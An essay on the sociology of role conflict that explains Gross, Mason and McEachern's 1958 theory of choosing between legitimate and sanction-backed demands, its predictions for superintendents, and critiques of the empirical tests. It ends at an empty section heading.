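# Legitimacy and sanctions in the choice between conflicting role demands

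## One job, two incompatible demands: the problem as it stood before 1958

Sociologists use the term "role conflict" when a person faces several expectations and cannot meet them all. A school superintendent, who runs a district's public schools, faces this conflict when teachers' pay comes up for review. The teachers want the superintendent to recommend a larger rise than the school board will accept, while the board wants a figure it can afford.

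In *Explorations in Role Analysis* (1958), Neal Gross, Ward Mason and Alexander McEachern proposed that a person in this situation decides by asking who has a right to make the demand and who will punish a refusal. When these considerations conflict, a person must choose between the rightful demand and the one with the heavier penalty. Someone must now also decide which of the two should take priority for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people and may take instructions from several of them at once.

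### The basic terms

A position is a place in an organisation or a society that one person can leave and another can fill, such as superintendent, sergeant or ward nurse. Gullahorn and Gullahorn (1962), in *Role Conflict and Its Resolution*, define a position by the expectations that tie it to the other positions around it, so describing a superintendent's job largely means describing what boards, teachers and parents think a superintendent ought to do. The person who holds the position is the role incumbent. An expectation, or demand, is a belief about what the incumbent should do, and whoever holds it is an audience. A teacher may predict that the superintendent will side with the board and still believe that the superintendent should not, but only the second belief is an expectation.

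Legitimacy is the incumbent's judgement that an audience has a right to hold its expectation. A board may be certain of its right to settle teachers' pay, but if the superintendent disagrees, the board's demand is illegitimate under the theory. According to the opening literature review in Rinehart's (1961) master's thesis, *An Analysis of Selected Role Conflict Variables*, Gross and his colleagues asked directly whether the individual or group had "a right to expect you to do this".

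Gross's question about "a right to ask" may combine a judgment about the standing of the person who asks with a separate judgment about whether the request is proper. At one Michigan State Police post, the commander ordered troopers to wash their patrol cars at the end of every patrol, whether or not the cars needed it. The order was the commander's own and not department policy. Rinehart argues that a trooper who hears Gross's question thinks about both the commander's rank and the washing, and gives one answer based on both. Other researchers soon changed the wording. Delbert Miller and Fremont Shull asked whether the expectation was "right and reasonable", which draws attention to the washing, while Howard Ehrlich asked troopers whether they were accountable to the person, which draws attention to the commander. The answers would plausibly differ, but this is untested because nobody put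 all three questions to the same troopers about the same order.

A sanction is a penalty or reward that the incumbent expects an audience to apply. Gross and his colleagues define it as behaviour "the primary significance of which is gratificational-deprivational". To measure it, they asked incumbents how the people behind each demand would react to a refusal. Rinehart reports that when Ehrlich asked state troopers what their various audiences would do to them for not complying, the troopers could not answer coherently. Ehrlich was left to ask instead whether the audience would insist.

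A demand's legitimacy and the power to punish refusal can vary separately. A local politician may have no right to ask for a relative to be hired but be able to make trouble if refused, while parents with a legitimate request may have no power to enforce it. The two are harder to separate in the incumbent's own mind. Gross and his colleagues assume that people who act against a legitimate expectation punish themselves for it, through what Rinehart calls "negative internal sanctions". One could then say that someone who meets a legitimate expectation is only avoiding another kind of penalty, which would erase the distinction between the two motives. The distinction holds only if we limit "sanctions" to what other people do and count guilt under legitimacy.

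Most of the early research dealt with people who hold two positions at once, such as an employee whose boss wants them to work on an evening when their spouse wants them at home. Sociologists call this interrole conflict. The superintendent's trouble over pay is intrarole conflict, in which audiences disagree about what a person in a single position should do. Gross and his colleagues considered both but focused on intrarole conflict, which is what "role conflict" means here unless otherwise specified.

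### Choosing, splitting the difference and slipping away

Samuel Stouffer (1949), in *An Analysis of Conflicting Social Norms*, came to the problem through the army. A non-commissioned officer's superiors expected him, as the agent of the command, to carry out an order even when his men thought it wrong. He was also an enlisted man who shared his men's often hostile attitudes towards officers, and the men rewarded him for siding with them and punished him when he did not. Some evidence suggested that he led badly unless his men trusted him to see their point of view, but the command could not tolerate open disobedience.

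From cases like this Stouffer concluded that a person whose groups make incompatible demands has only a few courses open. He names two as examples: to conform to one side and take the consequences from the other, or to give each side part of what it wants in the hope of keeping the sanctions small. Compromise, on this account, is a way of managing penalties. It often works because the members of any group differ in how strictly they hold a norm, and this variation weakens the penalty against any particular act. (His other example, the factory foreman, shows how much depends on the way one counts positions. Stouffer gave the foreman roles in two groups, whereas later writers made the foreman a standard case of one position under pressure from above and below.)

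There are also ways of meeting neither demand. Talcott Parsons, the leading American theorist of social systems at the time, noted in *The Social System* (1951) that a person may redefine the situation, act in secret, or keep the occasions apart so that the two sides never confront each other. Jackson Toby examined such devices in more detail in *Some Variables in Role Conflict Analysis* (1952). He argued that societies supply ready-made techniques that stop many conflicts before they start: rankings of obligations that serve as excuses, claims that a failure was accidental, rituals of etiquette, and permissible lies. When none of these is available, the person can repudiate one group, play the groups off against each other, stall, redefine the role, lead a double life, run away, or fall ill.

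The excuses Toby describes make it hard to separate legitimacy from sanctions. An employee who misses a day's work for a funeral is usually not punished, because the employer also thinks a death in the family matters more than a day's work. The employer's view of what is right determines whether he punishes the absence. An incumbent who can show that the other demand was more legitimate may therefore face a lighter penalty for refusing this one. A researcher who sees only that the incumbent met the more legitimate demand cannot tell whether he did so because it was right or to avoid punishment.

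### Whether anyone would find out

One way to tell them apart is to keep the duty the same and vary who will find out how it was carried out. Stouffer did this with students at Harvard and Radcliffe, in a study described by MacDonald (1971) in *An Empirical Measure of Internalization and Its Relationship to Reported Conformity Behavior*. Each student imagined proctoring (supervising) an examination and seeing another student cheat, then picked a punishment from a list. At first the cheat was a stranger, and the student answered under three conditions: neither the authorities nor student friends would hear of the proctor's part, only the authorities would, or only the friends would. Then the cheat became the proctor's room-mate and close friend, and the student went through the list again. Stouffer also asked what the students believed the authorities and other students expected a proctor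 to do.

A student seems to be responding to sanctions if they are severe when the authorities will hear what they did and lenient when friends will. A student who gives the same answer every time shows no sign of this. The two versions also differ in structure. In the version with the stranger, the conflict lies within the position of proctor, since the authorities and the students may disagree about what a proctor should do. The version with the room-mate adds a second position, that of friend.

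The study demonstrated a method more than it tested a theory, and MacDonald judged that it reached no substantive conclusions. Its lasting contribution was the idea that a norm is usually a "range of permissible behavior", a set of acts that a group will tolerate, rather than a single required act. If the ranges of two audiences overlap, the proctor can find a punishment that both will tolerate. If they do not, whatever the proctor does will anger at least one of them.

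J. P. Sutcliffe and M. Haberman varied the conditions more systematically in *Factors Influencing Choice in Role Conflict Situations* (1956). They gave people hypothetical dilemmas between a rule that applies to everyone and a special obligation to a particular person, and found that social sanctions, the social distance between the parties and publicity all affected the choice. People applied the general rule more often when the act was more public and when the offence was serious. The factors interacted, so the experiment yields no simple ranking of them.

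This is probably the best evidence from before 1958 that expected penalties affect people's choices. Parsons had made the related general point that sanctions lose force when they are slow or uncertain, and have none when the other party does not know what the person has done. The evidence has an obvious weakness, because when a choice is public, onlookers can punish people but can also remind them of what they already think they ought to do. A fair test would therefore need separate questions, for each demand, about whether others have a right to make it and what penalty is expected for not meeting it.

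People also differ in how they resolve role conflicts, apart from the situation. In *Role Conflict and Personality*, Stouffer and Toby (1951) gave students a questionnaire about several hypothetical conflicts and looked at whether each student kept favouring the same type of obligation. They treated this consistency as a personality predisposition and a continuum on which people could be placed. Gross and his colleagues later built a similar disposition into their own theory, which distinguishes incumbents who put legitimacy first, those who put sanctions first, and those who balance the two.

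A stated principle is an uncertain guide to conduct. MacDonald took up Stouffer's problem two decades later with American and Canadian students, and distinguished those who said that cheating is never justified from those who thought it justified to help a close friend. Of the first group, 68.4 per cent reported that they had never cheated in a college examination, compared with 41.5 per cent of the second. The association was weak (a Cramér's V of 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1), and nearly a third of the students who condemned all cheating reported having cheated. These are self-reports from a non-random sample, and they concern temptation rather than conflicting demands, so they bear only indirectly on the proctor.

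### What counts as a rightful demand

Penalties were fairly easy to define, at least on paper, but rights were harder. Parsons confined role conflict to "conflicting sets of legitimized role expectations". By legitimised he meant institutionalised, that is, established by the society or the organisation as part of the role. A demand without this backing was mere pressure. He restricted the term because a person can justify either course when institutions back both demands, and the ordinary defences against deviance, such as guilt and disapproval, are then much weaker. He thought such conflicts were a serious source of strain, and sometimes of social change.

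However, the definition removes one of the most useful facts for predicting a choice. If both demands are legitimate in every role conflict, legitimacy cannot explain why the incumbent met one and refused the other. The definition also excludes the superintendent who faces a proper request from the board and an improper one from an influential politician, even though that superintendent must also decide what to do. Gross and his colleagues included such cases by letting each demand be legitimate or illegitimate.

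Getzels and Guba (1954), in *Role, Role Conflict, and Effectiveness*, used a different definition, under which an expectation is legitimate when both the person who holds it and the person subject to it accept it. They criticized the studies by Stouffer and Toby, which posed dilemmas on paper, as "neatly contrived" and barely close to real life, and noted that Stouffer himself had asked for work in more natural settings. Their own subjects were air force officers who also taught in air force schools. In a military school the officer's role is the legitimate one, and the men who made it their major role experienced little conflict, while those who thought of themselves mainly as teachers were far more disturbed. Schools that kept strictly to military tradition also had less conflict.

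There was thus workplace evidence that legitimacy matters, but it concerned how troubled people were, not which demand they obeyed, and the men held two positions rather than one. "Mutual acceptance" is also a difficult test to use, because the demands that cause most trouble are often those whose legitimacy the two sides dispute. Under this definition, we can say only that acceptance of those demands is missing. Gross and his colleagues used the incumbent's judgement alone, which makes sense if the aim is to predict what the incumbent will do, since the incumbent chooses. However, people who have already decided to refuse a demand may find it convenient to believe that nobody had a right to make it.

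### The assumption of consensus

Much of this earlier work rested on the belief that everyone concerned agrees on what a role requires. The belief came from accounts like the one in *Toward a General Theory of Action* (1951), where Parsons and Edward Shils described how two people who deal with each other regularly come to hold expectations of each other "within relatively specific limits". When this picture is extended from a pair to a whole community, the superintendent has one job description, which the board, teachers, parents and superintendent all accept. Gill (1971), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Construct 'Role Conflict'*, illustrates the mistake by contrasting a chorus with an ensemble. A chorus watches the central character with one pair of eyes and praises or denounces him with one voice, whereas each member of an ensemble has a separate relationship with him and wants something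 different, as role conflict requires.

The assumption that everyone agrees on what a superintendent should do was false, and it also misled researchers, which was a large part of the case against it. Under this assumption, a superintendent who does something else is simply deviant, and the researcher looks for the cause in the superintendent. As Rinehart observes, the only conflict left to study is between a person's temperament and the demands of the job. If a superintendent disappoints the board because the teachers have asked for something different, the researcher concludes that the superintendent is bad at the job.

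Published work already contained evidence of disagreement, some of it about superintendents. August Hollingshead, in *Elmtown's Youth* (1949), described a superintendent who tried to please the board, the teachers, the pupils and the town, and pleased nobody. Melvin Seeman's *Role Conflict and Ambivalence in Leadership* (1953) found conflicting demands within a single group, Ohio teachers. They expected superintendents to build relationships with influential people in the community, to win pay rises for teachers, and also to know thoroughly what went on in the classroom. Some teachers did not want anyone to boss them, while others thought the superintendent should carry the decisions and the responsibility.

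Gross, Mason and McEachern devoted a chapter of their book to criticizing what they called the postulate of consensus. They treated agreement as a matter of degree that a researcher has to measure in each case, and they asked the incumbents themselves what each audience expected.

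## The 1958 theory and its 48 predictions

When a superintendent tells a researcher that the board wants one thing and the teachers another, Gross and his colleagues need five more answers to predict what the superintendent will do. The first four are whether each group has a right to make its demand and how each will react to a refusal. The fifth is whether rights or penalties matter more to the superintendent. All five answers describe the situation as the superintendent sees it.

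### From five answers to four responses

Two assumptions connect the answers to behaviour. The first is that people are inclined to meet demands they consider legitimate, because they reproach themselves for failing to, and inclined to refuse demands they consider illegitimate. Rinehart describes the incumbent as rejecting any responsibility to conform to an illegitimate demand, so a superintendent who faces two of them has a reason to refuse both. Refusing may still be uncomfortable. Reviewing *Explorations in Role Analysis* in 1960, Zbigniew Żechowski noted that an illegitimate expectation always puts some pressure on the person who faces it.

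The second assumption is that people act to keep penalties low. The definition of a sanction also covers rewards, but the predictions use only the penalties the incumbent expects for refusing a demand. A superintendent who would enjoy the teachers' gratitude for complying, but expects no trouble from them for refusing, therefore counts as facing a weak sanction.

The superintendent can respond in four ways: meet the first demand, meet the second, compromise by partly meeting both, or try to avoid meeting either. Suppose the board wants the superintendent to recommend a 3 per cent pay rise and the teachers want 8. The superintendent might recommend 3, 8 or something like 5, or might leave the recommendation to an outside adviser. Avoidance includes many of the devices that Parsons and Toby had listed, from stalling to falling ill, and the theory does not distinguish between them.

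Stouffer had suggested that compromise reduces penalties, but it does so only if meeting half of a demand brings less than the full penalty. This is plausible for a pay rise, but a board that dismisses any superintendent who goes above its figure will punish 5 per cent as surely as 8. Other demands allow no compromise, for example when parents want the superintendent to dismiss a teacher and the board wants the teacher to stay.

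### Three orientations

The two assumptions can imply different choices, and Gross and his colleagues expect people to differ in which one is stronger. Murton (1973), in *Role Choice Orientation of Michigan Public Community College Presidents in Collective Bargaining*, describes the three types they proposed and adapts the theory to college presidents, who stood between their governing boards and their faculties when the two negotiated.

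A person with a moral orientation stresses others' right to hold their expectations, and meets legitimate demands and rejects illegitimate ones "regardless of what sanctions are involved". A person with an expedient orientation tries above all to minimize penalties, and treats other people's rights as "irrelevant or of secondary importance". A moral-expedient person weighs rights and penalties about equally and acts on their "net balance". According to Murton, most decision-makers were moral-expedient.

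The theory needs a way to tell which type a person is before the conflict arises. If a researcher called a superintendent expedient because he gave in to a threat, the label could not explain why he gave in. Gross and his colleagues used a questionnaire of 37 statements about things a superintendent might do. Murton adapted it for his presidents and scored 25 statements. For each statement, the president chose between "absolutely must", "preferably should", "may or may not", "preferably should not" and "absolutely must not". Each "absolutely" answer earned one point, and the others earned none. The presidents' scores ran from 1 to 18, and Murton divided this range into thirds, classifying scores up to 6 as expedient, 7 to 12 as moral-expedient, and 13 or more as moral.

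The idea seems to be that people who see their duties as absolute will stick to them under pressure, while people who say "preferably" will look at the circumstances. Some of the answers fit this: of the 24 presidents, 20 said they absolutely must refuse to recommend dismissing a faculty member over a public complaint that they were convinced was invalid, and 15 said they may or may not compromise occasionally with local pressure groups. However, the score measures how firmly a president answers, regardless of what the president is firm about. One statement concerned "playing up to" influential local citizens. Two presidents answered that they absolutely must do this, and each earned a point towards a moral orientation. The cut-off points also depend on the group. A president who scored 12 was classed as moral-expedient in Michigan, but would have been classed as moral in a group whose highest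 score was 15.

Miller and Shull, who tested the theory on business and labour leaders, gave up the idea that orientation is a stable trait. They argued that a person's choice varies with the support of the group, the goals of the organisation and the values at stake. If they are right, researchers cannot use a questionnaire filled in beforehand to tell how somebody will approach a particular conflict.

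Rinehart describes three simpler models that Gross and his colleagues compared with the full theory. These models leave out orientation and predict everybody's behaviour from legitimacy alone, from sanctions alone, or from both. The questionnaire is only worth the trouble if the full theory predicts better than these models do.

### The 16 cases

A superintendent may regard a demand as legitimate or illegitimate, and may expect a strong or a weak penalty for refusing it, so there are four possible descriptions of each demand. Two demands give 4 × 4 = 16 cases, and a prediction for each of the three orientations in each case gives 16 × 3 = 48 predictions.

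The table follows the version that Murton printed for his college presidents, with "teachers" in place of "faculty". His presidents chose between four roles in the negotiations: agent of the board, spokesman for the faculty, mediator, and consultant to both sides. These roles stand in for the four responses, with the mediator representing compromise and the consultant representing avoidance. The consultant is a loose match for avoidance, since a consultant who gives both sides information on request does something for each of them.

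| Case | Board's demand, penalty for refusing | Teachers' demand, penalty for refusing | Moral | Expedient | Moral-expedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legitimate, strong | Legitimate, strong | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| 2 | Legitimate, weak | Legitimate, strong | Compromise | Teachers | Teachers |
| 3 | Legitimate, strong | Legitimate, weak | Compromise | Board | Board |
| 4 | Legitimate, weak | Legitimate, weak | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
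| 5 | Legitimate, strong | Illegitimate, strong | Board | Compromise | Board |
| 6 | Legitimate, weak | Illegitimate, strong | Board | Teachers | Compromise |
| 7 | Legitimate, strong | Illegitimate, weak | Board | Board | Board |
| 8 | Legitimate, weak | Illegitimate, weak | Board | Board | Board |
| 9 | Illegitimate, strong | Legitimate, strong | Teachers | Compromise | Teachers |
| 10 | Illegitimate, weak | Legitimate, strong | Teachers | Teachers | Teachers |
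| 11 | Illegitimate, strong | Legitimate, weak | Teachers | Board | Compromise |
| 12 | Illegitimate, weak | Legitimate, weak | Teachers | Teachers | Teachers |
| 13 | Illegitimate, strong | Illegitimate, strong | Avoid | Compromise | Compromise |
| 14 | Illegitimate, weak | Illegitimate, strong | Avoid | Teachers | Teachers |
| 15 | Illegitimate, strong | Illegitimate, weak | Avoid | Board | Board |
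| 16 | Illegitimate, weak | Illegitimate, weak | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |

The theory makes fewer distinct predictions than the figure of 48 suggests. The predictions do not depend on which audience is the board, so case 3 is case 2 with the names exchanged, and the same is true of five other pairs. That leaves ten different situations and 30 different predictions. These are still too many to check one at a time in a small study, and Murton, with 24 presidents, did not try to check them that way.

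### One pay rise, three superintendents

Suppose three superintendents, one of each orientation, face the same dispute over 3 or 8 per cent. All three think the board has a right to expect support for its figure and the teachers have no right to expect it for theirs. The board would let a refusal pass, but the teachers would strike. This is case 6. The moral superintendent recommends 3 per cent and accepts the strike, the expedient one recommends 8, and the moral-expedient one recommends something in between.

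If the teachers now drop the threat to strike, all three superintendents agree and recommend the board's 3 per cent (case 8). The expedient superintendent has nothing to fear from either side, and so does what the board has a right to ask.

If the teachers maintain their threat and the board now threatens to end the superintendent's contract, the moral superintendent still sides with the board. The moral-expedient superintendent then does too, because the penalties are now equal and only the board has a right to its demand. The expedient superintendent moves from 8 per cent to a compromise, hoping to soften both penalties (case 5).

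Suppose instead that the superintendents also come to see the teachers' demand as legitimate. If both the board and the teachers threaten strong penalties, all three superintendents compromise (case 1). If only the teachers do, the moral superintendent still compromises, while the other two give the teachers their 8 per cent (case 2).

The three orientations lead to the same response in seven of the 16 cases, so these cases can test the theory but can't show which orientation a superintendent has. The orientations lead to three different responses only in cases 6 and 11, where one demand is legitimate and the other carries the stronger penalty. The moral-expedient superintendent acts like the expedient one in 12 cases and like the moral one in nine, so the supposedly balanced orientation is closer to the expedient one.

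### Ties

The moral superintendent compromises when both demands are legitimate and avoids both when neither is, whatever the penalties. These predictions are based on a person who never considers penalties. Someone who merely gave penalties less weight might well let the threat of a strike decide between two equally legitimate demands, and there would be nothing immoral in doing so.

If refusing each demand would bring a strong penalty, the expedient superintendent compromises, whether or not the demands are legitimate. If neither refusal would bring more than a weak penalty, legitimacy decides. The expedient superintendent then acts as a moral one would, meeting the legitimate demand if there is only one, compromising if both are legitimate, and avoiding both if neither is. The definition of the expedient type can be read as making legitimacy either "irrelevant" or "of secondary importance",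 and the predictions follow the second reading.

If two demands are equally legitimate, the moral-expedient superintendent meets the one with the stronger penalty for refusal, and if the penalties are equal, the more legitimate one. If the demands are equal in both respects, the superintendent usually compromises. But if neither demand is legitimate and neither penalty is strong, the superintendent has no reason to do anything for either side and avoids both.

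Only six of the 48 predictions are of avoidance, and four of these are for the moral orientation. In the theory, avoidance is mostly what principled people do when neither side has a right to make its demand, even if both sides will punish them for it. This is a strange result if one thinks of avoidance as cowardly.

Ties in legitimacy may well be the norm. All 24 of Murton's presidents thought that the board chairman's expectation was legitimate, and 20 of them thought the same of the faculty leader's. Most also expected a strong penalty from each side. Only half of the presidents saw the two expectations as conflicting, but those who did would often have been in or near case 1, where all three orientations lead to a compromise. Donald Wolfe and Diedrick Snoek, whom Murton quotes, argued that a conflict becomes more intense as the weaker of the two opposing pressures gets stronger. By that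 measure, conflicts are most intense when both penalties are strong, and if both demands are also legitimate, the prediction is the same for all three orientations.

### What the net balance leaves open

A simple count reproduces all 16 moral-expedient predictions. A demand gets one point if it is legitimate and one point if refusing it would bring a strong penalty. The superintendent meets the demand with more points. If the demands tie at one or two points, the superintendent compromises. If neither has any points, the superintendent avoids both. In case 6, for example, the board's demand gets one point because it is legitimate, and the teachers' demand gets one because refusing it would bring a strike, so the superintendent compromises.

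The count gives a right and a strong penalty the same number of points, and Gross and his colleagues justify this only by saying that the person weighs the two about equally. Let a right be worth *r* points and a strong penalty *p* points, both more than zero. In case 6 the board's demand has *r* points and the teachers' demand has *p*, so the superintendent supports the board if *r* is larger and the teachers if *p* is larger. Case 11 is the reverse. The other 14 predictions are the same for any positive *r* and *p*, because in those cases the two demands are equal or one is at least as strong as the other in both right and penalty.

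Those 14 cases cannot show whether people put rights or penalties first. Someone who put rights first and used penalties only to break ties would act just like a moral-expedient person in them, and so would someone who did the reverse. A researcher can tell the three apart only in the two cases where a right and a strong penalty are on opposite sides. Gross and his colleagues got 91 per cent of their predictions right, though a 1975 article is titled *Gross, Mason and McEachern Have Not Really Verified Their Theory*. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of the relative weight of rights and penalties unless enough of the conflicts fell into those two cases.

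The theory also leaves out the sizes of the penalties. Murton had presidents rate the reaction they expected as none, weak, mild, moderate or strong, but counted the first three answers as weak and the last two as strong. A president who expected a moderate reaction from the faculty and a strong one from the board would have been counted as facing two equal penalties. Legitimacy is treated even more crudely, since a demand either has it or lacks it. In practice, a superintendent may think the teachers have some right to support but less than the board has, and may hold out against an angry meeting but give in to avoid dismissal.

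The theory also doesn't predict where a compromise will fall. In case 6, it would be counted as correct for both a superintendent who recommends 3.5 per cent and one who recommends 7.5, although the first has given nearly everything to the board and the second to the teachers. The figure each recommends would be better evidence of how much weight they gave to the board's right and to the threat of a strike than the fact that they compromised.

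Miller and Shull partly filled the gap with the principle that legitimacy matters more to the choice when the difference between the two penalties is smaller. This principle allows for degrees, and it fits the moral-expedient superintendent, who turns to legitimacy when the penalties are equal. It does not fit the expedient superintendent in case 5, who faces two equally strong penalties and compromises even though only the board's demand is legitimate. It also does not specify how large the difference must be before a superintendent gives up the legitimate demand for the one with the heavier penalty.

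## The test on Massachusetts superintendents

Gross and his colleagues tested the theory on 105 public school superintendents in Massachusetts. According to Murton's summary, the study also covered members of the superintendents' boards, but the predictions used only the superintendents' answers.

The researchers chose four situations in which a superintendent might face incompatible demands. These seem to have been the appointment of teachers, teachers' salaries, the school budget and the use of the superintendent's own time. On salaries, for example, they had to find out who wanted a high recommendation and who wanted a low one. They asked the superintendent whether "the individual or group named" had a right to expect what they wanted, and how they "would react if he did not do what they expected of him". In the same interview, he reported what he had done.

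Reducing the answers to one judgment of legitimacy and one of the likely penalty for each demand is hard, because several audiences may want the same thing. If the teachers and a local politician both want an 8 per cent rise, a superintendent may think that only the teachers' demand is legitimate but fear a penalty only from the politician. Rinehart met this difficulty in a study of police recruits, and argued that it must have interfered with some of the predictions about superintendents too, although Gross and his colleagues did not mention it.

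For each situation, the researchers left out superintendents who thought that all the audiences wanted the same thing. The results are therefore counts of conflicts rather than superintendents. With 105 superintendents and four situations, there could be at most 420 conflicts, and each superintendent could contribute between zero and four.

Gross and his colleagues determined each superintendent's orientation from the questionnaire of 37 statements about a superintendent's duties. They estimated the reliability of its scores at 0.884, where 1 would mean no random error. This high reliability means the questionnaire measured something consistently, but not necessarily a readiness to stand up to threats. Murton reports that most decision-makers were moral-expedient but gives no count for each type.

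### The full theory and the simpler models

The full theory correctly predicted the response in 91 per cent of the conflicts, and the models without orientation did less well. The table, based on Rinehart's account, shows how often legitimacy alone and sanctions alone gave the right prediction. The last column is calculated from the other two. If one model is right in 84 per cent of conflicts and another in 87 per cent, both must be right in at least 71 per cent.

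| Situation | Legitimacy alone | Sanctions alone | Both right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 87% | 71% |
| 2 | 27% | 79% | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 66% | 87% | 53% |

Sanctions (who would punish a refusal) predicted the Massachusetts superintendents' choices better than legitimacy (who had a right to ask) in every situation, though only slightly better in the first.

The sanctions model's overall score depends on how many conflicts each situation supplied, but it must lie between its lowest and highest scores, 75 and 87 per cent. The full theory predicted 91 per cent of conflicts correctly, an improvement of between 4 and 16 percentage points. This is a useful gain, because it reduces the errors from between 13 and 25 per cent of conflicts to 9 per cent. But sanctions alone were enough to predict most of the conflicts correctly, without any information about legitimacy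 or orientations.

Rinehart also reports that combining legitimacy with sanctions, while still leaving out orientation, did not improve the predictions. The obvious way to build such a model is to treat every superintendent as moral-expedient. Legitimacy can then change the prediction when the two penalties are equal, or when an illegitimate demand carries the heavier penalty and the other demand is legitimate. If adding legitimacy did not help, either these conflicts were rare or superintendents facing them did not favour the legitimate demand often enough.

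The improvement to 91 per cent must then have come from orientation. The full theory would make the same predictions as the combined model for moral-expedient superintendents, so the whole gain would have to come from the minority classed as moral or expedient. Suppose this minority supplied 40 per cent of the conflicts. To raise the overall score by 4 points, the theory would have to be 10 points more accurate than the combined model on those conflicts, and to raise it by 16 points, 40 points more accurate. This is a lot to expect from a questionnaire that measures how firmly people state their duties. It may have worked that well, but the claim needs separate evidence, such as the results for each type.

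### Why legitimacy failed in the second situation

A score of 27 per cent is very low. There are four possible responses, so the most common must account for at least a quarter of the conflicts. Predicting that response every time, without asking the superintendents anything, would have been right at least 25 per cent of the time. Predictions based on which demands were legitimate were at most 2 percentage points more accurate than this, and may have been less accurate.

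In at least 52 per cent of the conflicts in this situation (79 minus 27), the sanctions model predicted the outcome correctly and the legitimacy model did not. Some of these superintendents may have given up a legitimate demand for fear of refusing an illegitimate one, but the same score could arise if they thought both demands were legitimate. The legitimacy model then predicts a compromise, and it is wrong whenever a superintendent fully meets the demand that carries the heavier penalty for refusal.

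Rinehart gives the four results in order without naming the situations. If the second situation was the one about the superintendent's time, this explanation is quite plausible. Suppose a superintendent's family expects free evenings, while the board and the parents expect the superintendent at their meetings. The superintendent may well think they all have a right to ask, but the board can end the contract. Legitimacy alone predicts that the superintendent will divide the evenings, while sanctions alone predict that the superintendent will go to the meetings, which still meets a legitimate demand.

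Both demands may have been illegitimate, in which case the legitimacy model predicts avoidance. A superintendent who gave in to the heavier threat would again contradict the model, this time by obeying an illegitimate demand. The score of 27 per cent fits this explanation too. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know how many superintendents considered both demands legitimate, how many only one, and how many neither.

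The low score is much weaker evidence against a legitimacy-first rule that uses penalties to break ties. Like the sanctions model, such a rule predicts that the superintendent in the example would go to the meetings. The published percentages combine the conflicts in which the two would predict different choices with those in which they would agree.

### Guessing the commonest response

It is fairer to compare the theory's 91 per cent with the result of predicting the most common response for every superintendent than with random guessing among four responses, which would be right about a quarter of the time. If 85 per cent of the superintendents had sided with the teachers over pay, predicting that response for everybody would have been right 85 per cent of the time. We cannot tell how far the theory beat this kind of guess from the percentages of correct predictions alone, because they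 do not show how common each response was.

Murton's study of college presidents allows the comparison, and the result is discouraging. Ten presidents saw a conflict between the board chairman's expectation and the faculty leader's, and worked at colleges where the two sides negotiated. The full theory correctly predicted what two of them did. Six acted as agents of the board, so predicting that for every president would have been right three times as often.

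The theory's most common error, made in four of the ten cases, was to predict that a president would mediate when the president acted for the board. A president's duty to the board may count for more than a duty to the faculty, even when the president regards both demands as legitimate and expects a strong reaction from each side. The theory does not allow for such a difference. This result shows why the superintendent study needs the same test, but it does not show that the study would fail, because ten cases are very few and Murton's four roles were only rough equivalents of the original responses.

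Miller and Shull studied seven samples of business and labour leaders and were right in 71 per cent of cases, a better result than Murton's. According to Murton, their moral-expedient model did better on conflicts that people described from their own experience (62 per cent) than on conflicts the researchers had set out in advance (43 per cent). Miller and Shull took this as a sign that people give better information about their own lives. Another possible explanation is that people may describe a past choice in a way that justifies it.

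### One person's account of everything

The same doubt applies to the superintendents. The word "prediction" suggests that the researchers knew the rights and penalties first and then waited to see what happened. In fact a superintendent reported the rights, the penalties and the past choice in one interview. A superintendent who had refused the teachers might remember their demand as improper, or the board's threat as worse than it was, and either memory would make the theory look better. Murton also describes the theory as something the researchers developed to cap their study. If they already had the answers when they worked out the theory, the 91 per cent partly measures how well it fits the cases that suggested it. (Van de Vliert argued in 1975 that they had not really verified it.)

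It is hard to say which of the simple models faulty memory would favour more. People who gave in to a threat may exaggerate it afterwards to excuse their choice, which would favour the sanctions model. People who are proud of a choice may prefer to remember it as right, which would favour the legitimacy model. To rule out both biases, a researcher would have to record the rights and penalties before the decision and learn from someone else what the superintendent did.

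Superintendents may also be wrong about what their audiences want. Murton could check this for college presidents at 18 colleges, where the president, the board chairman and the faculty leader had all answered. Eight presidents thought the chairman and the faculty leader wanted different things, and four of them were wrong. The other ten saw no conflict, and seven of them were wrong. In all, 11 of the 18 presidents were wrong about whether a conflict existed. If superintendents are no better at this, the theory can at most explain how they respond to the conflicts they believe they have. A school board could not use it to predict its superintendent's decision without first finding out how the superintendent saw the dispute.

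Researchers could ask the audiences directly, as King (1972) did in *Role Pressures, Personality Characteristics and Extent of Job Satisfaction*, a study of 20 district superintendents in Newfoundland. King compared each superintendent's view of the job with the views of two board members, the board's business manager and three principals, and used the differences as a measure of pressure. Superintendents who differed more from their board members were more satisfied with their work, although King had assumed that those under more pressure would be less satisfied. A disagreement found by comparing questionnaires may not trouble the superintendent at all, which is a good reason to ask the superintendent as well.

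### Are rights and penalties separate in people's minds?

Comparing legitimacy with sanctions also assumes that superintendents can judge the two separately. Rinehart's own study suggests that this is difficult. In June 1960, during their first week of training, 58 recruits to the Michigan State Police answered questions about five possible conflicts, such as whether a trooper should report a colleague who neglected his duty. The recruits rated each of nine audiences, from post commanders to the press, on its right to hold its view and on how likely it was to act if troopers went against that view.

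The two ratings were positively related in all five situations. Rinehart's figures correspond to correlations between 0.43 and 0.58, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One reason is that organisations tend to give people who are entitled to issue orders the means to enforce them. A recruit may also form one general impression of an audience's importance and answer both questions from it. In either case, a model that uses only one rating owes part of its success to that rating's correlation with the other. This may be why the two models did almost equally well in the superintendents' first situation.

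In four of the five situations, legitimacy was more closely related than expected penalties to what the recruits said they would do, although both relationships were weak. In Ehrlich's earlier work with serving troopers, legitimacy also predicted choices better than the audience's insistence did in four of five situations, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Adding insistence to legitimacy did not make the predictions more accurate.

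Superintendents may know more about the penalties they face than troopers do. A superintendent deals with the board regularly and has a fair idea of what it will do if he defies it. Ehrlich's troopers could not give a coherent account of what their audiences would do to them, and the recruits had barely started the job. People can hardly be guided by a penalty for refusing if they do not know what it is. If so, the superintendents' results show what people do when penalties are clear, and they don't necessarily apply to every job.

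The comparison is rough, however, because Rinehart included recruits who saw no conflict between their audiences, whereas Gross and his colleagues left such people out. The recruits also said what they would do in a job they had not begun, while the superintendents described what they had done.

### What the superintendent wanted

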